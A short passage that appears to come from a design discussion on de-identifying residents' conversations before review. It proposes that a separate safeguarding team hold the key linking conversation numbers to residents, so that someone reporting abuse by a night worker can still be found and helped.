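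Removing names from the conversations before anyone reads them protects residents' privacy, but it also makes it harder to help someone who reports abuse. If a resident says that the man at night hits somebody, there must be a way to find out who she is and where she lives. Reviewers should not have the names, and the company should not be the only one able to look them up, because the man may work for it. A safeguarding team could hold the list that matches conversation numbers to residents, and look up a name only when a reviewer reports that somebody may be in danger.
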